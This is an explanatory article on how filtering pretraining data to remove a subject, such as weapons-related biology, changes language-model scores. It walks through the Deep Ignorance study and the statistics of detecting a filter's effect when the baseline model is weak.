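# Measuring how pretraining data filtering changes what language models can do, and why the size of the baseline model matters

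## What pretraining data filtering is and what its tests ask

Pretraining data filtering means deleting text from a language model's training data before training starts. Some developers do this to improve the model, deleting text they judge to be poor, such as spam or repetitive pages. Others do it to keep the model from learning about one subject, such as the biology behind weapons, and delete the text that teaches it. Researchers test a filter by training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then comparing the two. How much the comparison can show depends on how large the models are and how long they train.

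### Pretraining and its cost

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Most of the text comes from the public web. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew their text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens containing everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, collected before 2023.

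Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The same compute could train a model with half a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, or one with two billion parameters on 10 billion tokens.

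To learn which split gives the best model, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their final loss, a measure of prediction error explained below:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate model size. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter in practice. A model trained at that ratio is called compute-optimal. They tested the rule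 with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with the same compute on much less text.

The figure of 20 has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, refitted the formula under three readings of them, and got about 20 each time. But it is still a rule of thumb, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives 10 to 12 for models trained on two other text collections. That paper also found much the same ratio whichever method selected the text, which suggests that filtering experiments can use one ratio for the filtered and unfiltered models without putting either at a disadvantage.

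Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, so developers train the small models they release for far longer than the rule prescribes. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the published figures for 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among ordinary (dense) models of one to ten billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,900 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, the one-billion-parameter model in the example would take 52 times as much compute to train. A filtering experiment at the compute-optimal ratio therefore tests models trained on much less text, for their size, than the ones people use.

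### Loss, accuracy and the chance level

Loss is the average, over all the tokens of a test text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token contributes 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 with the tokenizer that Mohri and colleagues used. Their one-billion-parameter model reached 3.37, the same loss as if it had given each correct token a probability of about one in 29. Researchers can measure loss on any text, so they can track how well a model predicts text about medicine separately from text about philosophy.

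Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Studies of filtering repeatedly use two public multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and WMDP. MMLU covers 57 school, college and professional subjects. WMDP tests knowledge that serves as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 questions with four options each.

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% of them right on average, which is the chance level. The score above chance is accuracy minus the chance level. A filter can remove at most the score above chance of the baseline model, which is trained on unfiltered data. A perfect filter, which leaves the model only able to guess, would lower accuracy by 25 points if the baseline scored 50%, but by only two points if it scored 27%.

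A model can score better than random guessing without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. A score in the forties on the full benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model knows any biology. The researchers also tested their models on a subset without the questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

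### Two purposes, two kinds of success

Quality filtering means deleting poor-quality text to make the model better overall. A developer who has enough compute to train on only a fraction of the web would rather select that fraction than sample it at random, hoping for lower loss and higher benchmark scores from the same compute. Mohri and colleagues report that a standard filtering recipe, RefinedWeb, keeps only 13% of the raw crawl, and a stricter one, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.1%.

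Removal filtering means deleting the text about a subject, called the forget domain, so that the model does not learn it. The retain domain is the set of subjects in which the model should stay as good as the baseline. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, want a model that is as bad as possible in the forget domain and close to the baseline in the retain domain. Their forget domain is medicine, and the subjects they try to protect include biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, apply the same standard to models that treat a protein's chain of amino acids as text. They delete viral proteins, and consider the filter more successful the more the model worsens on viral proteins without getting worse on the rest.

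Removal filters usually delete much less than quality filters. The stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A removal filter has to lower the model's score on the forget domain while preserving its score on the retain domain, and these goals conflict. Any filter can lower the forget score if it deletes enough, so a drop in that score means little unless the retain score is checked too.

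A null result also means different things for the two purposes. If a quality filter doesn't change the scores, the developer can conclude that it isn't worth using at that model size and budget. If a removal filter doesn't change the scores in the forget domain, the filter may have missed the text that mattered, or the baseline may never have learned the subject, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

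### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a list of words. In quality filtering, the list may contain words that a document should have. One common rule keeps a page only if it has at least two occurrences of everyday English words such as "the", "of" or "with", and Mohri and colleagues found that it discards half of the raw crawl. In removal filtering, the list is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues used one with about 6,000 terms distinctive of weapons-related biology, which catches any document containing two or more of them. Looking up words takes so little computation that ordinary processors can do it for hundreds of millions of documents, but a list cannot distinguish a paper on growing a pathogen from a news report about an outbreak.

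Small text classifiers do better at that. A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to some category, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the target text but also more harmless text. DCLM-Baseline scores quality with fastText, a very lightweight classifier. O'Brien and colleagues trained a larger one, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. In their softer filter, it reviewed only the documents that the blocklist had already flagged, and they estimate that this review used 0.83% as much compute as training the language model.

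A third method is to prompt a large language model with a description of the subject and have it judge each text. This is flexible and needs no training data, but running the model over an entire pretraining collection would take a great deal of compute, so researchers tend to use it indirectly. Rathi and Radford had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier on those labels. O'Brien and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write the blocklist.

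Most filters keep or delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford argue for filtering single tokens instead, because a model can learn a skill from fragments. They cite GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases on English pages. To prevent this, a document filter would have had to delete every page containing such a phrase. Their token filter has two versions. In loss masking, the medical words stay in the text as context, but the training program ignores the model's predictions of them. In removal, the program also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

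None of these methods is exact. The best token classifier in Rathi and Radford's study still disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. An experiment therefore measures the effect of a particular filter, including its mistakes. A disappointing result may be due to the classifier's errors, in which case it isn't evidence against leaving the subject out of the training data.

### Who runs these experiments, and the obstacle they meet

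Developers of commercial models routinely filter pretraining data to select good text and exclude some material. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and says that more tailored filters for individual harms will come later. Such reports seldom say whether the filtering had any effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) criticizes developers for often omitting how much data they filtered and how much compute they used to do it, which makes it hard to explain why filtering seems to have worked in some models and failed in others.

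Safety researchers are interested in filtering because it is hard to make a model unlearn something, and a user with some skill can often undo later training that teaches it to refuse. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their makers cannot monitor use, recall copies, or rely on outside safeguards, which users can switch off, so keeping knowledge out of the model during training is one of the few protections that remain after release. Some makers of biological models already do this. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Filtering is also a point of comparison for other methods, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares it with a design that puts each sensitive subject into a separate module of the model.

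Still, few groups have published careful tests. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that co-led the weapons-biology study *Deep Ignorance*, gives two reasons in a blog post about the study: academics and non-profits have lacked the money to pretrain models, and companies have the money but prefer not to reveal their data to competitors or to lawyers in copyright cases.

Testing filters is difficult mainly because it is expensive. A filter acts before training, so each version needs its own training run. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train. By the formula above, each 6.9-billion-parameter model in the weapons-biology study took about 190 times the compute of the one-billion-parameter example, and Chinchilla, a model from 2022, took about 4,900 times. Researchers can therefore usually compare several filters only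 in small models.

Small models, however, may know almost nothing about the subject being filtered. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject studied in place of a dangerous one, because they did not have the resources to train models large enough to show any signal on truly dangerous capabilities. Even in medicine, their baselines below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for question benchmarks to be informative. If a baseline scores 26% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, the filtered model would score almost the same whether the filter deleted every relevant document or none.

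## How a filtering experiment compares two models

A filtering experiment is a controlled comparison between a baseline model and a filtered one. The two models should differ only in their training text, so that researchers can attribute any difference in their scores to the filtering. But filtering also reduces the amount of training text and changes its mixture of sources.

In their weapons-biology study, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with far more scientific papers and practice questions. In this final phase, called annealing, the training program restarts the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, and then lowers it to zero. The web text came from DCLM, a collection its makers had already filtered for quality, so the "unfiltered" baseline lacks only the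 biology filter.

### Labelling text and setting a threshold

Researchers have to define the forget domain with examples before a filter can delete anything. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the WMDP team, which supplies 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge about biological weapons and 66,360 papers on general biology. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the weapons-related papers. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers. Some of the 6,178 terms on the final blocklist are narrow, such as "subgenus sarbecovirus", but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", occur on many harmless pages.

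Almost all of the labelled examples are scientific papers, but web text also covers biology in lectures, news and exam questions. A classifier trained only on papers may miss the same facts in another form. To reduce this risk, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 documents from the web collection, and had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and more readable articles.

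WMDP's makers wrote biology questions from papers in the weapons-related set, so the labels used for filtering target the same material that the test covers. This is a sensible way to find out whether filtering can work at all, but a developer whose labels match the real danger less closely would probably see a smaller effect.

The next step is to choose a threshold for the classifier. ModernBERT splits a long document into chunks and scores each one. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes a document if any chunk has about a 1% chance or more of being relevant. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents from the main phase and 2.02% from the final phase.

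They chose the lower threshold because it deleted about 5% of the final-phase text, and they did little tuning to avoid fitting the filter to the test. If researchers instead train models at several thresholds and report the one with the best test scores, the published effect will tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

### Missed documents and mistaken deletions

The study's two main filters differ only in the final phase. The strong filter uses the blocklist alone throughout. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase, about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% in the final phase. In the final phase, the weak filter removes a document flagged by the blocklist only if the classifier also flags it, which lowers the share removed to 4.96%.

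If a filter misses relevant documents, the experiment will understate what a perfect filter would do. To estimate how often this happens, O'Brien and colleagues ran the blocklist on labelled documents set aside for testing. It flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but that figure covers only scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The researchers had drawn their labelled web documents from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of these. Adding the 1,027 relevant web documents to the test set raised the share flagged from 98.02% to 98.21%, exactly the increase expected if the blocklist caught every one. The share of relevant web pages that it missed is unknown.

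Mistaken deletions can lower the score in the retain domain. More than half of the test documents that the blocklist flagged were harmless. The classifier also wrongly approved some documents for deletion, including a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the training text because labelling enough of it would have been a lot of work, but they think mistaken deletions are common.

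In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised that deleting about a tenth of the training data made little difference to most general benchmarks. This moved them towards thinking that filters more often delete too little than too much. The inference is reasonable for the abilities they tested, but their benchmarks would not reveal a loss in, say, veterinary medicine or the history of epidemics.

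### Refilling the training set

If the filtered model simply trained on what was left, it would train for less time, and that would cause part of any difference in the scores. Experiments therefore usually train both models on the same number of tokens, with the same compute and number of steps. This suits a developer whose compute budget is fixed. A developer who has run out of text might prefer to know what happens when the filtered model trains for less time, but that comparison combines the effect of removing the subject with the effect of training less.

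If the researchers have more text than they need, they can replace the missing tokens with new documents from the same source, after running them through the same filter. Otherwise the model has to train on some of the remaining documents again. O'Brien and colleagues repeated documents, training their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data. If the deleted documents were of average length, about 42 billion tokens were missing from the main phase, and the filtered model trained twice on about 9% of the remaining text. That amount of repetition seems unlikely to matter much.

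Repetition would matter more with a quality filter. A filter that keeps 2.1% of a web crawl would reduce a collection of 500 billion tokens to about 10 billion, and a model would have to go through that text nearly 50 times to train on 500 billion tokens. A poor result might then reflect the repetition, even if the filter had chosen the text well. To test only the filter's choice of text, researchers need a much larger collection of raw text or a much shorter training run.

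Counting tokens is also more complicated when the filter works on single words. With loss masking, two models can process the same number of tokens while one learns from fewer, because the training program ignores that model's predictions of the medical words.

Researchers can also choose replacement text that protects the retain domain. Most of the documents that the filters deleted in the final phase came from the web and from Semantic Scholar, a collection of scientific papers, so random replacements would have left the filtered model with less scientific text. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues used replacements that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These were mostly harmless texts with scientific vocabulary, and they kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

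O'Brien later called the choice of replacement a subtle but important setting, and said that adding extra general biology had offset most of the damage to benign knowledge. The published scores are consistent with this. The model with the weak filter scored 44.82% on MMLU, and the model with the strong filter scored 43.21%. But the weak filter also deleted about half as many documents in the final phase, so the higher score could be due to the replacements, to deleting less, or to both.

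The replacement text also affects what the experiment measures. A filtered model that receives extra general biology might match the baseline on biology questions because the new text made up for losses that the deletion caused. This is good news for a developer, but the added biology is a confound for a researcher who wants to measure the effect of the deletion alone. That researcher would do better to draw the replacement at random from the remaining text.

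### Training both models

Both models should be trained from scratch. A model that has already trained on the full text may have learned the subject, and filtering its later training data would not remove that knowledge. The models also need the same number of parameters, batch size and learning rate schedule. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the released baseline model, states that all these settings were identical across the study, and that researchers can therefore make causal claims about the effects of filtering.

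A single pair of runs gives only a noisy estimate of a filter's effect. Every training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. Two models that train on the same data with different seeds will get somewhat different scores. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With n runs on each side, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/n). If σ is one point, a filter would have to change the score by nearly three points, or two standard deviations of the difference, to stand out clearly in a single pair.

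O'Brien and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds. Each complete run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and the compute contract for all of the pretraining came to $476,000, so repeating runs would have been expensive. Filtering took little compute by comparison, equal to 0.83% of one model's training compute. That includes making the training labels, training the classifier and applying the filter to both phases, and about half of it went into having Llama write synthetic examples. The weak filter, which skips the classifier in the main phase, took 0.61%.

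The researchers chose a training length just long enough for the baseline to pass 50% on the full WMDP biology test, which covers the forget domain, and used the rest of their compute to train more filtered models. They also put more science data into the final phase than the recipe they had adapted, to give the baseline a strong score on this test. Both choices gave the baseline a capability that filtering could reduce. The total of 550 billion training tokens is about 80 per parameter, four times the compute-optimal ratio but far below the usual figure for released models of this size.

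### Testing the forget and retain domains

O'Brien and colleagues tested the forget domain in two ways. The multiple-choice version consists of 868 WMDP biology questions, which remained after the researchers removed 405 that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The cloze version, with 1,076 questions, never shows the model the list of options and instead compares the probabilities that it gives to the text of each answer. Chance is 25% in both. For the retain domain they used MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. One of these is LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. EleutherAI gives the following scores, all in percent:

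| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.5 | Same | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 46.85 |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | Same | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | Blocklist alone | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 |
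| Blocklist alone | Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 (weak filter) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone (strong filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 |

On the full WMDP biology test, including the questions that are easy to guess, the baseline scored 52.79%, the model with the strong filter 39.91% and the model with the weak filter 41.16%.

All five filtered models scored well below the baseline in the forget domain, but the size of the drop depended on the test format. In the cloze version, the weak filter removed 9.6 of the baseline's 11.3 points above chance, and the strong filter removed all of them. In the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed 9 of the baseline's 18 points above chance, and the strong filter removed 7.6. Some of the remaining points may reflect biology that the filtered models learned from documents the filters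 missed or allowed. Some may come from clues in the answer options, because the researchers kept any question that at least one of the three other models failed to guess.

The scores do not show which of the two main filters works better. The model trained with the strong filter answered 12 more multiple-choice questions correctly than the one trained with the weak filter, even though the strong filter removed more of the relevant text. On the cloze version of the test, it answered 25 fewer correctly. Differences this small could easily come from the random seed or the choice of test questions.

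Such accidental differences can be large on LAMBADA. The model with the weak filter beat the baseline by 7 points, and it is hard to see why deleting virology papers would help a model finish a passage of fiction or conversation. Before the final phase, the baseline scored higher, at 63.03% compared with 60.82% for the model trained on text filtered by the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues also report a baseline score of 51.87% in a separate experiment, which cuts the weak filter's advantage to about two points. A reader who saw only the 7-point difference might conclude that removing biology improves reading comprehension.

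The evidence for a drop in the forget domain is stronger. The drop appears with every filter and in both test formats. It was also present before the final phase, when the model trained on blocklist-filtered text scored 5 points below the baseline in multiple choice and 10 points below in the cloze version. However, every comparison uses the same baseline run. If that run happened to do unusually well on WMDP, all the differences would be too large, and detecting this would require another baseline run.

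In the retain domain, the baseline scores 0.1 to 1.8 points higher on MMLU than the filtered models. In the separate experiment, the baseline scores 45.70% and the weak filter 44.74%, a gap of about one point, compared with 0.1 in the table. "No loss" therefore means no loss larger than about a point. Some decline is expected, because four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological or medical and overlap with the deleted text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 other subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects are so close to the forget domain that a lower score would not count as damage. They found only minor effects on either group.

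A filtered model can also do badly on a test because its training data contained fewer examples of the test's format. The filters may have deleted biology exams, and with them some examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the baseline and the model with the weak filter further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, after filtering those documents with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, and the difference between them stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop.

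Both versions of WMDP test what a model has stored in its parameters, not what it can do with a document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of weapons-related papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but close to the baseline when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models but left them able to use those facts when a user or a search tool supplies them. The filtered models also resisted later training on the subject for much longer than models protected only by changes made after pretraining.

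### What a random-deletion control would add

A model trained on filtered text differs from the baseline in the subject it lacks, and also in having fewer distinct documents and more repetition. To separate these effects, researchers can train a third model. For this control arm they delete the same number of tokens at random and refill the training set in the same way. If S stands for a score, the total effect of the filter splits into two parts:

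S(baseline) − S(filtered) = [S(baseline) − S(random)] + [S(random) − S(filtered)]

The difference between the baseline and the random-deletion model measures the effect of having less distinct text, while the difference between the random-deletion model and the filtered model measures the effect of which text the filter chose. Random deletion also removes a little of the forget domain, but if it removes 8% of all text, about 92% of the relevant documents remain, so the random-deletion model's forget score should stay close to the baseline's.

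The control would be most useful for explaining a loss in the retain domain. Suppose a filtered model scores 1.7 points below the baseline on MMLU, as the strongly filtered model did. If the random-deletion model loses the same amount, the cause is the smaller collection, and the developer should look for more text. If the random-deletion model loses nothing, the filter is deleting documents the model needs, and the developer should improve the classifier or choose better replacements.

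O'Brien and colleagues report no such arm, but their mildest filter provides some of the same evidence. With the threshold at 0.5, it deleted less than 1% of the main-phase documents and about 2% of the final-phase documents. The model still scored 5 points lower on the multiple-choice version of WMDP and 7 points lower on the cloze version. Deleting so little text at random would be very unlikely to have this effect, so most of the drop must come from the content of the deleted documents.

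It is harder to tell which deleted papers lowered the WMDP score, because the filters removed much ordinary biomedical research along with the weapons-related papers, and a model trained on less biomedicine of any kind might do worse on WMDP. A stricter control would delete random documents from the same sources in the same proportions, for example one random biology paper for each biology paper that the filter removed. If the filtered model still scored much lower than the control model, the drop would be due to the weapons-related papers.

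Experiments on quality filtering often have a random control built in. When there is more raw text than the model can use, the baseline trains on a random sample of it, with the same number of tokens as the filtered model and no repetition. The comparison then measures whether the filter selects better text than random sampling does.

### The limits the authors state

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model size and one subject. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which test facts but not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. Their models handle only text and were not trained to follow instructions. They also warn that deleting so much data may have changed the models in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

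The paper also acknowledges that its baseline is weak for its size. On the same 868 multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.63%, almost 40 points above chance, compared with only 18 points above chance for the baseline. A model that learns more from its training text might also learn more from the relevant documents that a filter misses. The study cannot test this because all of its models have the same number of parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. The paper lists the effect of scale as a question for future work.

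## Why a weak baseline model hides the effect of a filter

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, but they report scores on medical question benchmarks only for the largest. They note in a footnote that the smaller baselines were too weak to give a signal. They see this as a wider problem because some existing tests for removed knowledge require abilities that appear only in large models.

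Statisticians call this a floor effect because a score already near the lowest a test normally gives has little room to fall.

### How far a filter can lower a score

Suppose that guessing gets a share c of the questions right, and that a model knows the answers to a share k and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)c = c + (1 − c)k

A filter that removes a fraction r of this knowledge leaves the model knowing k(1 − r) of the answers. Its accuracy falls by

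(1 − c)kr

The baseline scores (1 − c)k above chance, so the drop is r times that amount. A filter that removes half of the knowledge removes half of the points above chance, whether there are many or few.

On a test of 1,200 four-option questions, about the size of WMDP-Bio, a baseline that scores 27% has learned 32 of the answers and gets 292 more right by chance. With a perfect filter, the model would answer those 32 questions at chance too and get eight of them right. It would lose 24 correct answers, or 2 points. A baseline that scores 50% has learned 400 answers, and with a perfect filter it would lose 300 correct answers, or 25 points.

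Real models also have partial knowledge, for example when they can rule out two of the four options. The formula counts this as full knowledge of a smaller number of answers. The limit on the drop still holds unless the filtered model systematically chooses wrong answers and scores below chance.

### How large a drop has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked about a subject, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions:

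SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On 1,200 questions, the standard error is 1.28 points for a score of 27% and 1.25 points for a score of 25%. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is √(1.28² + 1.25²) = 1.79 points. A difference is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.5 points here. The 27% baseline can lose only 2 points, so a drop to 25% would not be significant.

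The same calculation for stronger baselines gives:

| Baseline accuracy | Answers known, out of 1,200 | Largest possible drop (points) | Drop needed for significance (points) | Share of knowledge a filter must remove to cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 32 | 2 | 3.5 | impossible |
| 30% | 80 | 5 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 35% | 160 | 10 | 3.8 | 38% |
| 40% | 240 | 15 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 4.0 | 16% |

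The noise stays about the same from row to row, so the drop needed for significance hardly changes. A better baseline makes the filter's effect easier to detect because the same filter causes a larger drop.

These thresholds are also optimistic, because if the true drop is exactly 4 points, the measured drop will be smaller about half the time. With a 50% baseline, the filter has to remove about 23% of the knowledge to give an 80% chance of a significant result. With a 30% baseline, even a perfect filter gives a significant result only about 80% of the time.

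With a 27% baseline, the effect of a perfect filter would be statistically significant in only about one experiment in five, and in about one in eight the filtered model would score higher than the baseline. The significant results would also overstate the effect, because each would show a drop of at least 3.5 points when the true drop is 2. A reader who saw only these results would think the filter removed more knowledge than the baseline contained.

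O'Brien and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training their baseline until it scored above 50%. Even a baseline that scored 50% might know little biology, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. If it relied mainly on that shortcut, filtering might lower its score by only 4 points, which is about the smallest drop that a test of 1,200 questions can detect. Their filtered models scored more than 11 points below the baseline on the full test, so biology knowledge must have contributed more than 4 points to the baseline's score.

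Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Under the Influence* that the drop from filtering grows as the baseline improves. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair, where guessing gets 50%. For one pattern, the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, the baseline scored 41% with 130 million training tokens, and filtering lowered the score by 15 points. The baseline scored 73% with 1.3 billion tokens and 86% with 5.6 billion, and the drops were 27 and 32 points.

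The weakest of these models scored below chance because they tended to prefer the wrong sentence, and filtering lowered their scores further. Chance is therefore not the lowest possible score, at least in tests where a model has a consistent preference. The scores are rough because this test had only 100 sentence pairs and the researchers trained each model once.

### Pairing, more questions and more training runs

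The calculation above treats the two scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy ones, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two models' results question by question and calculating the standard error of those differences:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

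ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. If the two standard errors are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30%.

An experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues illustrates the benefit of comparing the two models fact by fact. They tested 601 facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, after removing sentences that supported the facts the baseline had learned. The baseline got 18.8% right and the filtered model 3.7 points less. If the two scores were independent, this drop would be 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. But they also report that the filtered model lost 52 facts that the baseline knew. A net loss of 3.7 points is about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have gained about 30 that the baseline got wrong. With these counts, the paired standard error is 1.5 points and the drop is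 about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant.

Pairing helps much less when the baseline is weak, because the correlation comes mainly from answers that both models know. If a perfect filter removes all 32 answers known to a 27% baseline, the two models share no known answers. If they also guess independently, the correlation is zero and the threshold stays at 3.5 points. With a 50% baseline and a filter that removes 12% of the knowledge, the models still share 352 known answers. Pairing then lowers the threshold from 4 points to 3, just enough to detect that filter's effect.

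Models trained on similar text probably make similar guesses, which would raise the correlation between their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. By this rule of thumb, detecting an effect would take a drop of 2.5 points from the 27% baseline or 2.8 points from the 50% baseline, but the 27% baseline can fall only 2 points before it reaches chance.

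A longer test would eventually solve the problem. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference on a single question. With the 27% baseline and a perfect filter, V is about 0.385 and δ is 0.02, so the test needs about 7,500 questions. If the filter removes only half of the knowledge, δ halves and the test needs about 30,000 questions. For comparison, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop.

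Even these numbers hold only if the questions are unrelated. If several questions concern the same paper or passage, a model that answers one correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, so each extra question adds less information. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier evidence that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the effects that researchers claim.

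Researchers can also train each model several times with different random seeds and average the results for each question. This works well near chance, where most of the variation comes from guesses (about 93% of the score's variance for the 27% baseline), because guesses average out over repeated runs. With 1,200 questions, eight runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a perfect filter, if guesses are independent across runs. For the same compute, researchers could instead train one pair of models 2.8 times as large, which may be better if the larger baseline scores well above 30%.

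Wang points out that the spread between runs does not show how much the score depends on the choice of questions, because every run answers the same ones. Reporting only this spread makes the result look more precise than it is, unless the aim is to measure performance on those particular questions.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic has published an experiment in which the baseline model scored fairly close to chance. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, and drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to match the unfiltered one in number of examples. They describe the model size only as "medium".

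The researchers tried six classification methods, by their own count, to find the harmful documents:

- They fine-tuned a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on examples of harmful and harmless text.
- They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of the prohibited content. A second version of the prompt emphasized a different aspect of the subject.
- They compared how well two models predicted a document. One was an ordinary model and the other had specialized in harmful text, through either fine-tuning or examples in its prompt. If the specialized model predicted the document much better, they labelled it harmful.
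- They trained a fastText classifier on single words and pairs of adjacent words.
- They searched for the names of dangerous items and measured how densely these occurred in a document.

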